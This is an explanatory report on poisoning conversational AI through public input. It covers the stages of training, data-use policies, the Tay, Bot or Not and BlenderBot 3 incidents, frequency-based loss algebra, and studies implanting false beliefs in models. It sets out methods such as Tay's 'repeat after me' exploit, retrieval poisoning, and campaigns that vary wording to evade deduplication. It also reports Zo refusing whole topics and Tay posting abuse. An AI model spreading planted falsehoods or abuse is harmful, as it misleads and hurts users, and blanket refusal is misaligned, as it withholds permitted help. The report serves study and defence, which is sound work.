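# Data poisoning of conversational AI systems through coordinated public input

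## What data poisoning by the public means, and how a chatbot is trained

Data poisoning means deliberately putting material into the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. This report covers conversational models, which are language models that a company has trained to answer people in dialogue. A chatbot is a product built on one of these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. All three learn partly from material that ordinary people supply, so an attacker doesn't need to break into anything. A forum post or a conversation with the chatbot might be enough.

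People have worried about this since at least 2016, when users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to repeat abuse. Whether people can make a current chatbot assert a falsehood depends a good deal on which stage of training the falsehood enters, because the stages differ in how much material they use, who chooses it and how long its effect lasts.

### What the public supplies at each stage

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model's predictions are close to random. After each one, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation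 slightly more probable. Over millions of sentences, the predictions become good. Several continuations are usually plausible ("right", "around", "back"), and the model picks among them with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so predicting a false sentence well counts as much as predicting a true one. The finished model also contains no list of facts that an engineer could correct. Most of what it has learned exists only as a pattern across its weights. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training text, which is probably too strong as a general claim about language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes methods for extracting passages of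 training text from them.

The public contributes to pretraining through web text. OpenAI lists public web pages, forums, blogs and posts among its sources, alongside material from business partners and text generated by its own models, and it says it may train on what people write in an open discussion. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the best use of the computing power spent on it. No staff could read that much, so developers rely mostly on software to select the text. OpenAI, for instance, filters out spam and hate speech and takes steps to remove duplicates. Extracting text, filtering it and removing duplicates is called curation. Vassilev and colleagues think the size and variety of the sources give attackers a large opening, and they warn that finding poisoned items in a big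 corpus may be very difficult.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, many of them dialogues that demonstrate good responses. Paid trainers write some of these examples, and users' conversations with the chatbot can supply others, so what a person types today may become training text for a later version.

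The next stage is preference tuning, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback in the literature. People compare or rate the model's answers, and training then makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some raters are paid. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers judge whether answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. Ordinary users also rate answers with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

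After these stages, the weights normally stay fixed until the company trains the model again. Chatbots generally don't change their weights during a conversation, although people often suppose that they learn from each one as it happens. But many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model along with the question. Google notes that Gemini bases some answers on Search results. The public can affect these answers without any training, through any page that the search can find.

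### Which companies train on users' chats and ratings

By late 2026 the default at all three of the companies named above was to train on consumers' conversations unless the user objected.

OpenAI states in *What if I want to keep my history on* that data sharing for training is enabled by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that opting out covers only new conversations. If a person who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For business customers and programmers who use OpenAI's programming interface (API), data sharing is off unless they opt in.

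On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans where the user's setting allowed. The company presented this as giving users a choice, and a pop-up window asked existing users to decide by 8 October. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change less favourably, saying that Anthropic had previously trained only on data from people who opted in and would now train on data from everyone who didn't opt out. Both descriptions are accurate, but Wheeler's is more useful for estimating how much public text reaches the model. Anthropic also extended the time it keeps such chats from 30 days to five years, and the five-year period covers feedback too. The change did not apply to its services for workplaces, governments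 and schools, or to access for programmers.

Google's Keep Activity setting is on by default for users aged 18 or over, according to Google's help page. While it is on, Google may use their chats to train its generative models. When it is off, future chats are not used for training unless the user sends feedback, in which case Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats. The same terms seem to apply to paying subscribers. The anoni.net community inferred this after comparing Google's documents on 8 November for *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) and finding no separate rule for subscribers.

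Until that month, Gemini users who wanted to keep their chat history also had to accept training. Google then announced a way to separate the two, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. On 30 November it introduced a similar control for Search, Maps and Shopping history, described in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026). Both controls are opt-outs, so people who never open their settings presumably still contribute training data.

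Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French survey of chatbot privacy settings, reported that Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok also use conversations by default. It reported that Meta's rules vary by country and give people in the European Union a right to object.

These are the companies' rules for what they may do. It is much less clear how many chats they select and by what criteria; Google says only that its reviewers see "a subset". The opt-outs are meant to protect privacy and do little against poisoning, because someone who wants to influence a model will not opt out.

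### Attacks, mistakes and campaigns

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. People often use the term "poisoned" more loosely, for chatbots that had no adversary or whose training data was not affected.

Retrieval poisoning means planting material where a chatbot will find it when it searches, which leaves the model's training data and weights unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat control over the documents a model reads at answer time as a separate capability from control over its training data. A person reading a wrong answer may not be able to tell which kind of poisoning caused it, but the remedies are quite different.

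Poisoning can train a backdoor into a model, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The model can answer normally when the trigger is absent. Someone spreading a false claim usually wants the error to appear for anyone who asks, however they word the question. Evidence that backdoors are easy to plant is therefore only indirect evidence about how easy it is to plant false claims.

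"Model belief" is shorthand for a claim that a model produces in response to differently worded questions and uses in its reasoning. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. It distinguishes such claims from cases where a model reproduces a sentence from its training text when a question closely matches it, but can give a different answer when the wording changes. Calling that a belief would overstate what the attacker had achieved.

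Poisoning also requires intent. If a guidebook misprints a date and forty websites copy it in good faith, a model may well learn the wrong date, but this is not poisoning because there is no adversary. Posting the wrong date on purpose is poisoning, or at least an attempt at it. A coordinated campaign has a plan and the appearance of independent sources. It can be many people acting together or one person running many accounts to look like many people.

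In pretraining, the same sentence in the same places has the same effect on the weights whether the people who wrote it were lying or mistaken. Motive does affect how the text spreads. A campaign can vary its wording to get past the removal of duplicates, choose sites that developers are likely to collect, and start again after a correction, whereas an honest error spreads wherever people happen to copy it and tends to stop once someone corrects it. A wrong answer from a chatbot, even one that matches a known propaganda claim, is therefore weak evidence of an attack. An investigator would need to know something about how the text got into the training data.

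### One wrong date, followed through the system

Take an invented town, Tarnwick, whose bridge opened in 1931. Somebody wants chatbots to say 1913.

The most obvious way to plant the false date is to post it in a comment on a local-history forum. Months later a developer's crawler may copy the page, and if the comment survives curation, pretraining slightly adjusts the model's weights to make "1913" a more likely continuation of text about the Tarnwick bridge. Any true mention of 1931 has the opposite effect. If the model does learn the false date, the error is spread across weights that also serve many other purposes. Deleting the comment at this point doesn't change the model. The error can last as long as the company keeps that model in service, and it can return in the next one if the comment, or an archived copy of it, is still in the training data. Few people check the opening dates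 of small bridges, but if someone notices the error, the company could fine-tune the model on the right date or attempt machine unlearning, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as selectively removing the influence of particular training data.

If a user tells a chatbot that the bridge opened in 1913, the model may repeat that date for the rest of the chat, because it predicts its next words from text that includes the conversation so far. The model has not learned the date, which is lost when the chat ends unless a memory feature saves it. Some chatbots have such a feature, which can carry the date into the same user's later chats (Google keeps information that a user has asked Gemini to save until the user deletes it), but other users still get 1931.

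The date reaches them only if the company selects that conversation for training and the training changes the weights enough to matter. With Anthropic's five-year retention, a single chat could be used to train several successive models. Anthropic promises to leave deleted conversations out of future training, but deleting a conversation doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it.

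A rating works less directly, since a thumbs up contains no date. The user must first get the model to answer "1913" and then approve the answer. If the company trains on that approval, the answer becomes somewhat more likely for everyone. The change is stored in the model's weights and lasts as long as one made in pretraining. OpenAI may receive the whole conversation along with the rating, including the claim the user typed. In describing this, OpenAI does not explain how it turns a rating into a training signal or how much one person's rating counts.

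Retrieval needs none of this. Once a search engine has indexed the forum page, a chatbot that searches for the Tarnwick bridge may find the comment and answer "1913", perhaps with a link. The date is stored on the page and in the search engine's index, not in the model. The error is therefore quick to plant and, in principle, quick to remove, because the answer can change as soon as the index includes a moderator's correction. If no moderator corrects the comment, it could keep causing wrong answers for years, including from models released long after it was written.

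The same comment can affect answers through search this week and enter a model's weights next year. A reader usually can't tell from a single wrong answer which has happened, but asking again with search switched off helps. If the chatbot then gives the correct date, 1931, the false one probably came from a page it had looked up. If it still says 1913 in a fresh chat with no saved memories, and keeps giving that date when the question is reworded, the error is more likely in the weights.

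## Chatbots that learned from the people talking to them

Some earlier chatbots picked up what people typed and reused it within hours or days, unlike today's chatbots, whose weights stay fixed between rounds of training. The best known is Tay, which Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and took offline within a day, after it had posted a stream of racist messages. Most of the worst messages seem to have a more mundane explanation than the usual account, that users taught the chatbot to be racist, though that account may be partly true.

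### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay to chat like an American woman aged 18 to 24, and put it on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay's technology came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that already had 20 million registered users, mainly in China. It describes both as programs that store conversations, search them for similar situations and use the results to rank possible replies. A present-day conversational model instead generates each answer from its weights. Improvisational comedians supplied some of Tay's material. Microsoft described the rest only as "public data", which *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (New America, 2019) criticised as too vague for outsiders to check the data for bias.

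Microsoft advertised that Tay would learn. "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," one of its researchers said before the release, in an interview quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. The company had added some vulgarity filters and written replies on a few sensitive subjects. It had run similar bots in China and Japan without this kind of trouble.

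The most detailed timeline comes from Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, who went through the relevant threads for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay began at 11:00 on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking outsiders. For nearly six hours they goaded Tay more or less at random. They got some laughs, but Thomas saw no sign that they had changed its behavior. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever text followed the request "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with a demonstration.

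After that the abuse spread quickly. BuzzFeed News reported that when Tay refused to make an antisemitic remark, one user got it to do so by starting the repeat game. Others noticed and joined in, and word reached 8chan, a similar forum. Users also gave Tay a photograph of Hitler to exploit a picture game in which it circled a face and added a caption.

Tay signed off just past midnight, about 16 hours after its first message. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, roughly 100 a minute, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Neff and Nagy put the total at over 93,000. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, including a call for genocide.

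On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and took responsibility for a "critical oversight". The company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that Lee did not specify what Microsoft had overlooked. The company never publicly explained how the vulnerability worked. People still dispute whether Tay learned the abuse and whether anyone coordinated it.

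### Did Tay learn the abuse or repeat it on command?

The blogger Davi Ottenheimer, who drew early attention to the repeat function, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that Tay had learned nothing from its abusers. He reported analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that users had almost always dictated the objectionable ones. Users then took screenshots of only Tay's reply, so that the remark appeared unprompted. Ottenheimer posted only a small, non-random sample, so this finding is hard to check. However, The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat.

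Thomas first wrote that dictated text entered Tay's language system and became available for later conversations, but he soon withdrew the claim because he could find no evidence that Tay had reused any of it. In his next post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he proposed that the repeat function was a rule left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that answered from hand-written scripts. The match isn't very close, because in the ALICE script he found, "repeat after me" produced a refusal to play word games, and only "repeat this" produced an echo. Ottenheimer called the analysis "scientific proof", but Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong.

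Many other accounts say that Tay did learn. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed the abuse until it could produce abuse on its own, and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gave much the same account. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces entries from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, says users skewed Tay's dataset towards racist language using the repeat function.

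The evidence for this view is messages that nobody dictated to Tay. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes a reporter who only teased Tay about pop music and got a crude remark about rape in reply.

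So Tay could produce abuse that users hadn't dictated. But that abuse might have come from the public data Microsoft used before the launch. MIT Technology Review blamed a training set full of nasty tweets, though it offered no evidence, and Microsoft's website described the data as "cleaned, and filtered". Thomas thought Tay had produced the Gervais answer by filling a stock sentence pattern with loosely associated words from a large body of text, and it seems an unlikely sentence for anyone to have taught it.

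Better evidence of learning would be if Tay had repeated a distinctive phrase that users introduced on 23 March to someone who hadn't mentioned it, but none of these accounts documents such a case. Echoing on command therefore probably explains most of the worst tweets. Tay may also have learned during the day, but this is unproven. If it did, it may not have been through training in today's sense. A program that stores and searches conversations could repeat one user's sentence to another hours later, which is closer to retrieval poisoning than to changing a model's weights.

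One group of users pressed Tay to support Gamergate, an online movement whose followers harassed women in the video game industry. When asked about it early on, Tay replied "i think i do". Later it answered questions about Gamergate with nearly identical messages condemning the movement. The Washington Post suspected that Microsoft's staff had stepped in, while Thomas thought the messages came from a rule against trolling. Under either explanation, a fixed reply overrode anything the users had taught it.

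### Was the attack coordinated?

Microsoft used the word "coordinated" from the start. The journalist Jesse Walker replied in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (2016) that some of the users might have worked together, but that nothing about the episode required it. Making a chatbot say something outrageous is an obvious joke, and thousands of people can think of it separately. Walker added that outsiders constantly mistake a subculture's spontaneous activity for an organised conspiracy.

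Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* sides with Microsoft and criticizes the many news stories that treated Tay as a reflection of online conversation and ignored the group that had deliberately polluted it. IEEE Spectrum likewise reported that a 4chan post linked to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist and misogynistic language.

Thomas's timeline fits something in between. During the first six hours, people on /pol/ had a common target but no common method, and they achieved little. After 16:55 they had a method that anybody could copy. This was coordination in the sense that strangers followed published instructions, but the timeline shows no sign of assigned roles or an agreed message. Microsoft has not said how many accounts took part or how they were connected, which outsiders would need to know to settle the question.

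One person was enough to make Tay's repeat function work, and the crowd mainly added volume and publicity. Tay is therefore poor evidence about how many people it takes to change what a model has learned.

### Bot or Not, a clearer case

A smaller project from 2014 is better evidence that users can teach a chatbot abusive language. The programmer Anthony Garvan made *Bot or Not?*, a game in which players chatted with an unseen partner and guessed whether it was a person or a program. The program reused phrases from its earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan tested it by typing "Hi!" and received a racial slur in reply.

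Players' comments showed that some had worked out that the bot would eventually repeat what people typed, and "a handful of people" had then flooded it with racist messages, Garvan wrote in an essay quoted in NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*. He removed the slurs and changed the game so that it mocked people who tried to put them back, which at least partly fixed the problem.

Unlike the accounts of Tay, this one comes from the person who built the system and could inspect it. A few users typed abuse, and the bot later repeated it to someone who had typed only a greeting. But the bot was reusing phrases, and nobody had taught it a claim that it would give consistently when questions were worded differently.

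Thomas quotes a similar story from an anonymous developer on the forum Hacker News, whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after its launch. Judging by the logs, a single hostile user was responsible. The developer left the bot running to see whether other conversations would dilute the abuse. After a few months it was much less racist, though it still produced an occasional slur. Nobody else has checked this anecdote, but it is an early report of dilution reducing the effects of poisoning without eliminating them.

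### BlenderBot 3 and the search for trolls

In 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that its developers hoped to improve through conversations with the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in a sample of those conversations to be of low quality. They judged 42% of the low-quality messages, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. These figures come from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a Meta study of how a system might learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls.

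In their main experiment, they took messages that earlier crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and divided them among simulated users, around ten each. About a tenth of the messages were unsafe. Half the users were "helpers", whose labels were correct, and the rest were trolls of one type or another. The researchers then trained a small model on 200 of these messages to tell safe from unsafe language, and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

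The standard troll reversed the correct label 80% of the time. The "master troll" did the same with messages that were hard to classify, and the "lazy troll" often labelled at random. "Safe" and "unsafe" trolls gave every message the same label. The "gaslight troll" submitted only unsafe messages, worded so that the danger was hard to detect, and labelled them all safe.

To find suspicious labels, Ju and colleagues divided the training data into parts and checked each part with a model trained on the others. The simplest filter dropped every message whose label differed from that model's prediction. A second filter first dropped all messages from users whose labels differed too often, then dropped individual suspicious messages from the remaining users. The table gives the error rates; guessing would give about 50%. The last column shows the error rates with perfect removal of the troll data.

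| Users in the training data | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Half standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Half master trolls | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Half safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Half unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Half gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

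Against most trolls, then, a user's record is useful, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. A gentler version of the idea gave each message a trust score:

score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other messages)

Trust here means the probability the checking model gave to the user's chosen label, and α sets how much the message itself counts. The method then dropped messages with low scores. It reduced the error with standard trolls to 15% and, unlike the other user-based filters, did no harm when every user was a helper.

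Gaslight trolls defeated all of these filters, and most of the filters made matters worse. Ju and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such disguised messages, so the checking model could not learn that the labels were wrong.

This matters for organised groups, which the study did not simulate. Its trolls did not coordinate on a message. All the filters work by detecting labels that disagree with the rest of the data, and a group that consistently promotes one claim can supply much of the data on that subject. Its members would then agree with the checking model, and the filters might mistake an honest user for a troll. This is an inference from how the filters work, but the gaslight result also suggests it.

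Ju and colleagues also tested the trust score on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and the score identified bad messages more accurately when it included the user's other messages. In this test, though, the trust ratings came from an existing classifier trained on other data in an earlier study, so the trolls had no influence over it. The classifier was also designed to detect unsafe language, so it would have had no basis for flagging a polite message that gave the wrong year for the opening of the Tarnwick bridge.

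### From live learning to periodic retraining

Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, ran from 2016 to 2019 and avoided trouble mostly by refusing to discuss topics such as politics and religion. If a user persisted, it could leave the conversation, saying "im better than u bye". The large chatbots that followed were retrained periodically, partly on stored conversations, instead of learning from each message as it arrived.

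Tay's failure may have encouraged this change, but there are other good reasons for it, since training a large model is expensive and a company will want to test the result before releasing it. The delay makes an attack harder. Tay's users could see within seconds whether a trick had worked and tell others how to do it. Someone who types a false claim into a current chatbot may wait months for a new model, and even then can't easily tell whether the company used the conversation. Meanwhile, the company can filter the stored text and compare each user's messages with one another, as Ju and colleagues did.

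Periodic retraining also has drawbacks. Garvan could delete slurs from his bot's stock of phrases, but a false claim that gets through the filters and into a large model's weights is much harder to remove. Ju and colleagues left open whether a system that repeatedly learns from its own conversations would correct its mistakes or compound them.

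## How a falsehood in the training text becomes a model's answer

Suppose the false date for the Tarnwick bridge has survived curation, and the training text also contains a larger number of passages with the right date. The date the model gives depends mainly on how often each one appears and what kind of text surrounds it. A few lines of algebra are enough to predict an idealised model's answer. Real models differ from that prediction in several ways, some of which researchers have measured.

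### What the training loss rewards

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly these are tokens, but words will do here.) The training procedure then computes a penalty, the loss, from the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = −log(probability given to the actual next word)

The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 4.6 for a probability of 1 in 100, and infinite for a probability of 0. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

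Now take every passage that reaches the same point, say "The Tarnwick bridge opened in". A fraction f of them continue with the false date, 1913, and the rest with 1931. If the model gives 1913 the probability p and 1931 the probability 1 − p, its average loss is

L(p) = −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

The minimum lies where the slope is zero:

−f/p + (1 − f)/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = f

So the loss is smallest when the model's probability for the false date equals the date's frequency in that context. The same holds for any claim with two possible answers, such as yes and no. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true.

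If 50 of 1,000 relevant passages are false, f is 0.05, and a model that gives 1913 a 5% probability has an average loss of 0.199. A model that gives it only 1% is closer to the truth but has a higher average loss, 0.240.

The answer users see also depends on how the chatbot chooses words from its probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, about one answer in 20 will say 1913. If it always picks the likeliest answer, nobody will get 1913 until the false passages outnumber the true ones, and then everybody will. Many systems fall between these two because they sharpen the probabilities before sampling. A "temperature" of 0.5, a common setting, would reduce the 5% to about 0.3%. Someone who asked the chatbot the question two or three times would probably miss the error at any of these rates.

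In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) set up a conflict of this kind by training GPT-2 XL, a small and now old language model, on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the biography came in two versions that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. A model trained on only one version of each biography put almost all its probability on one answer. The model trained on the conflicting versions put appreciable probability on competing answers, as the formula would suggest. The two models' predictions became more certain in much the same way from layer to layer, and differed only in the last few layers.

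We can also expect probabilities to match frequencies for a general reason. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would lower its loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, developed this argument and tested it on models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. Models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy. But they lost this match after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, and also when they reasoned step by step before answering. Finished chatbots have usually had such tuning and often reason step by step. The 5% is therefore a reasonable guess for a pretrained model but a poor one for the chatbot built on it, which might answer 1913 more or less often.

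The formula also describes a model that has learned all it could from the text, but a real model may learn almost nothing about a bridge mentioned only a handful of times in trillions of words. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, so the model may be guessing at rare facts whether or not the text was poisoned.

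### How the setting changes the answer

A model's answer depends on how often a claim appears in a particular context, and models are good at recognising contexts. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 passages come from one local-history forum, and 48 of those wrongly say 1913. The other 940 come from newspapers and council records and contain the remaining two errors. A model that couldn't tell the sources apart would do best by giving 1913 a probability of 5% everywhere. If it could tell them apart, it should give 1913 a probability of 80% after text that reads like the forum and about 0.2% after text that reads like a newspaper. Learning which sources say what would therefore reduce its average loss substantially, from 0.199 to 0.044.

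Such a model would answer 1913 in one setting and 1931 in another, even if it always picked the likeliest answer. The two answers are consistent as predictions, since each is what that kind of writer would probably have written. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models do something like this on a large scale, grouping speakers with shared features into "personas" and using the persona to separate true statements from false ones. The paper supports this idea with evidence from language models and an artificial set-up, but still calls it a hypothesis.

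For a chatbot, the setting is a dialogue in which an assistant answers questions. Developers choose mostly accurate dialogues for fine-tuning, which probably makes the answers resemble careful sources more than the forum. That helps if careful sources mention the bridge, but if people discuss it only on the forum, the model has no better source to imitate.

### Falsehoods that people already repeat

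Some false claims are so common that nobody needs to plant them. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of 817 questions, was an early attempt to measure how often models repeat them. It introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer with a high likelihood under the model's training text. *AI Deception* (2023) quotes one example, that people who crack their knuckles may develop arthritis. In the algebra, f is high for such claims in the contexts where people usually discuss them.

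*TruthfulQA* predicted that larger models would do worse on these questions, because a larger model fits its training text more closely, misconceptions included. The problem still looked serious in 2023, when GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got fewer than 60% of the multiple-choice questions right, according to *AI Deception*. The prediction has been a poor guide to newer models. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model with less than a twentieth of the weights of the largest GPT-3, scores 0.70 without any special preparation. The two scores may come from different versions of the test, so the comparison is rough.

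It's unclear how reassuring this is. Newer models differ from GPT-3 in their data and fine-tuning as well as their size, and some may have trained on the test questions, which have been public since 2021. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether truthfulness benchmarks merely track general capability and computing power. Famous misconceptions are also easier to handle in one respect, because people have written so many corrections of them. A claim that somebody invented last month has no such corrections, so a good score on *TruthfulQA* is weak evidence of how a model would handle it.

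### Lies and honest mistakes

A false sentence changes a model's weights in the same way whether its writer was lying or mistaken, so any difference between lies and honest mistakes has to come from the sentences taken together. People who misremember a date tend to give different wrong dates, while people running a campaign will all give the same one.

This matters a good deal when a chatbot picks the likeliest answer. Imagine that only 400 of 1,000 passages give the right date for the bridge. If the 600 errors are spread evenly over 20 wrong years, each of these has 3% of the passages and 1931 wins easily with 40%. If all 600 say 1913, the false date wins. (A chatbot that sampled in proportion would be wrong 60% of the time either way, but in the first case its users would get many different wrong years, and might notice.)

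So far this is only the frequency rule at work. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether training favours the correct answer beyond that. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of problems the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. He then measured

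share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer))

A model that reproduced the frequencies would score 50% under both conditions. Adding up all the wrong answers matters because comparing the correct answer with only one of them, as earlier studies usually did, can be misleading. When errors are scattered, each wrong answer gets only a small share of the probability, so the correct answer wins that comparison even if it is no more likely than all the wrong answers combined. An earlier version of Krestnikov's study made this mistake.

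At 86 million weights, the largest size in the main experiment, the correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent false rule. The second figure is slightly below 50%, apparently because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. In models of up to about 3 billion weights, Krestnikov varied how the errors in the training text were chosen from the possible ones. When the choice followed a pattern the model could learn, the correct answer's share fell from 55% to 43%.

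These models were tiny by current standards, and most of the work was on mathematics, where correct answers follow rules. An opening date doesn't follow from a rule, so training might not reduce the influence of scattered errors about it in the same way. The correct answer did beat one other consistent rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, by 55.6% to 44.4%, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Still, the main result suggests that training offers little protection against a falsehood that is internally consistent. Lies are more likely to be consistent, but some honest errors are too, such as a guidebook misprint that forty websites copy.

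### Implanting beliefs on purpose

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it. They usually use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of documents that take the false claim for granted and the researchers train another model on them. A poisoner would want a result close to this, so these experiments are the best evidence on how training on a falsehood affects a model.

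In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to technical errors (Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane) to claims that contradict basic science (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

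They then tested how deeply the models held the false beliefs. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. In another test, they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. Except for the most absurd claims, the beliefs mostly survived these tests. Some models argued back, citing supporting details from the false documents.

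Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, on questions about six implanted facts. Its position changed partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

The absurd claims held up less well. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could also identify it as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Asking whether such a model believes the law is too simple, because it tends to use the law in one setting and reject it in another.

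Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity to predict whether it is processing a true or a false statement. Ordinary probes generally classed the implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained partly on other implanted claims, identified most of the false claims as false but missed the most plausible ones. Even a successful result is ambiguous, because the probe may be detecting some quirk of the synthetic documents.

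By contrast, models that got the false fact only in their instructions would use it in tasks but often dropped it under challenge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to remove this kind of difference but still found it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about as many as 10,000 false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, hoping that the model would learn to accept anything in the tag. On simple questions about new facts, the rate at which it accepted them rose from 9% to 86%. But when a user pushed back, it abandoned the fact more often than models trained on that fact alone. A date that a user types into a chat therefore probably influences the model less, even while the chat lasts, than one it learned in training.

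Sutradhar and Roger found that training models on a single false fact also made them worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. Their scores on three standard capability tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not notice the problem.

None of this shows that strangers can easily implant a belief through the public web. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, the effect typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and half the text in the fine-tuning run supported the one claim. A campaign's posts would be a tiny part of the pretraining text, though whether their number or their share matters more is a separate question. The probability the model assigned to the false answer beforehand predicted fairly well whether the implant would succeed. Across several model families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief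 in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with model size.

### When the answer and its consequences come apart

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital, and trained matching models on the true statements. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

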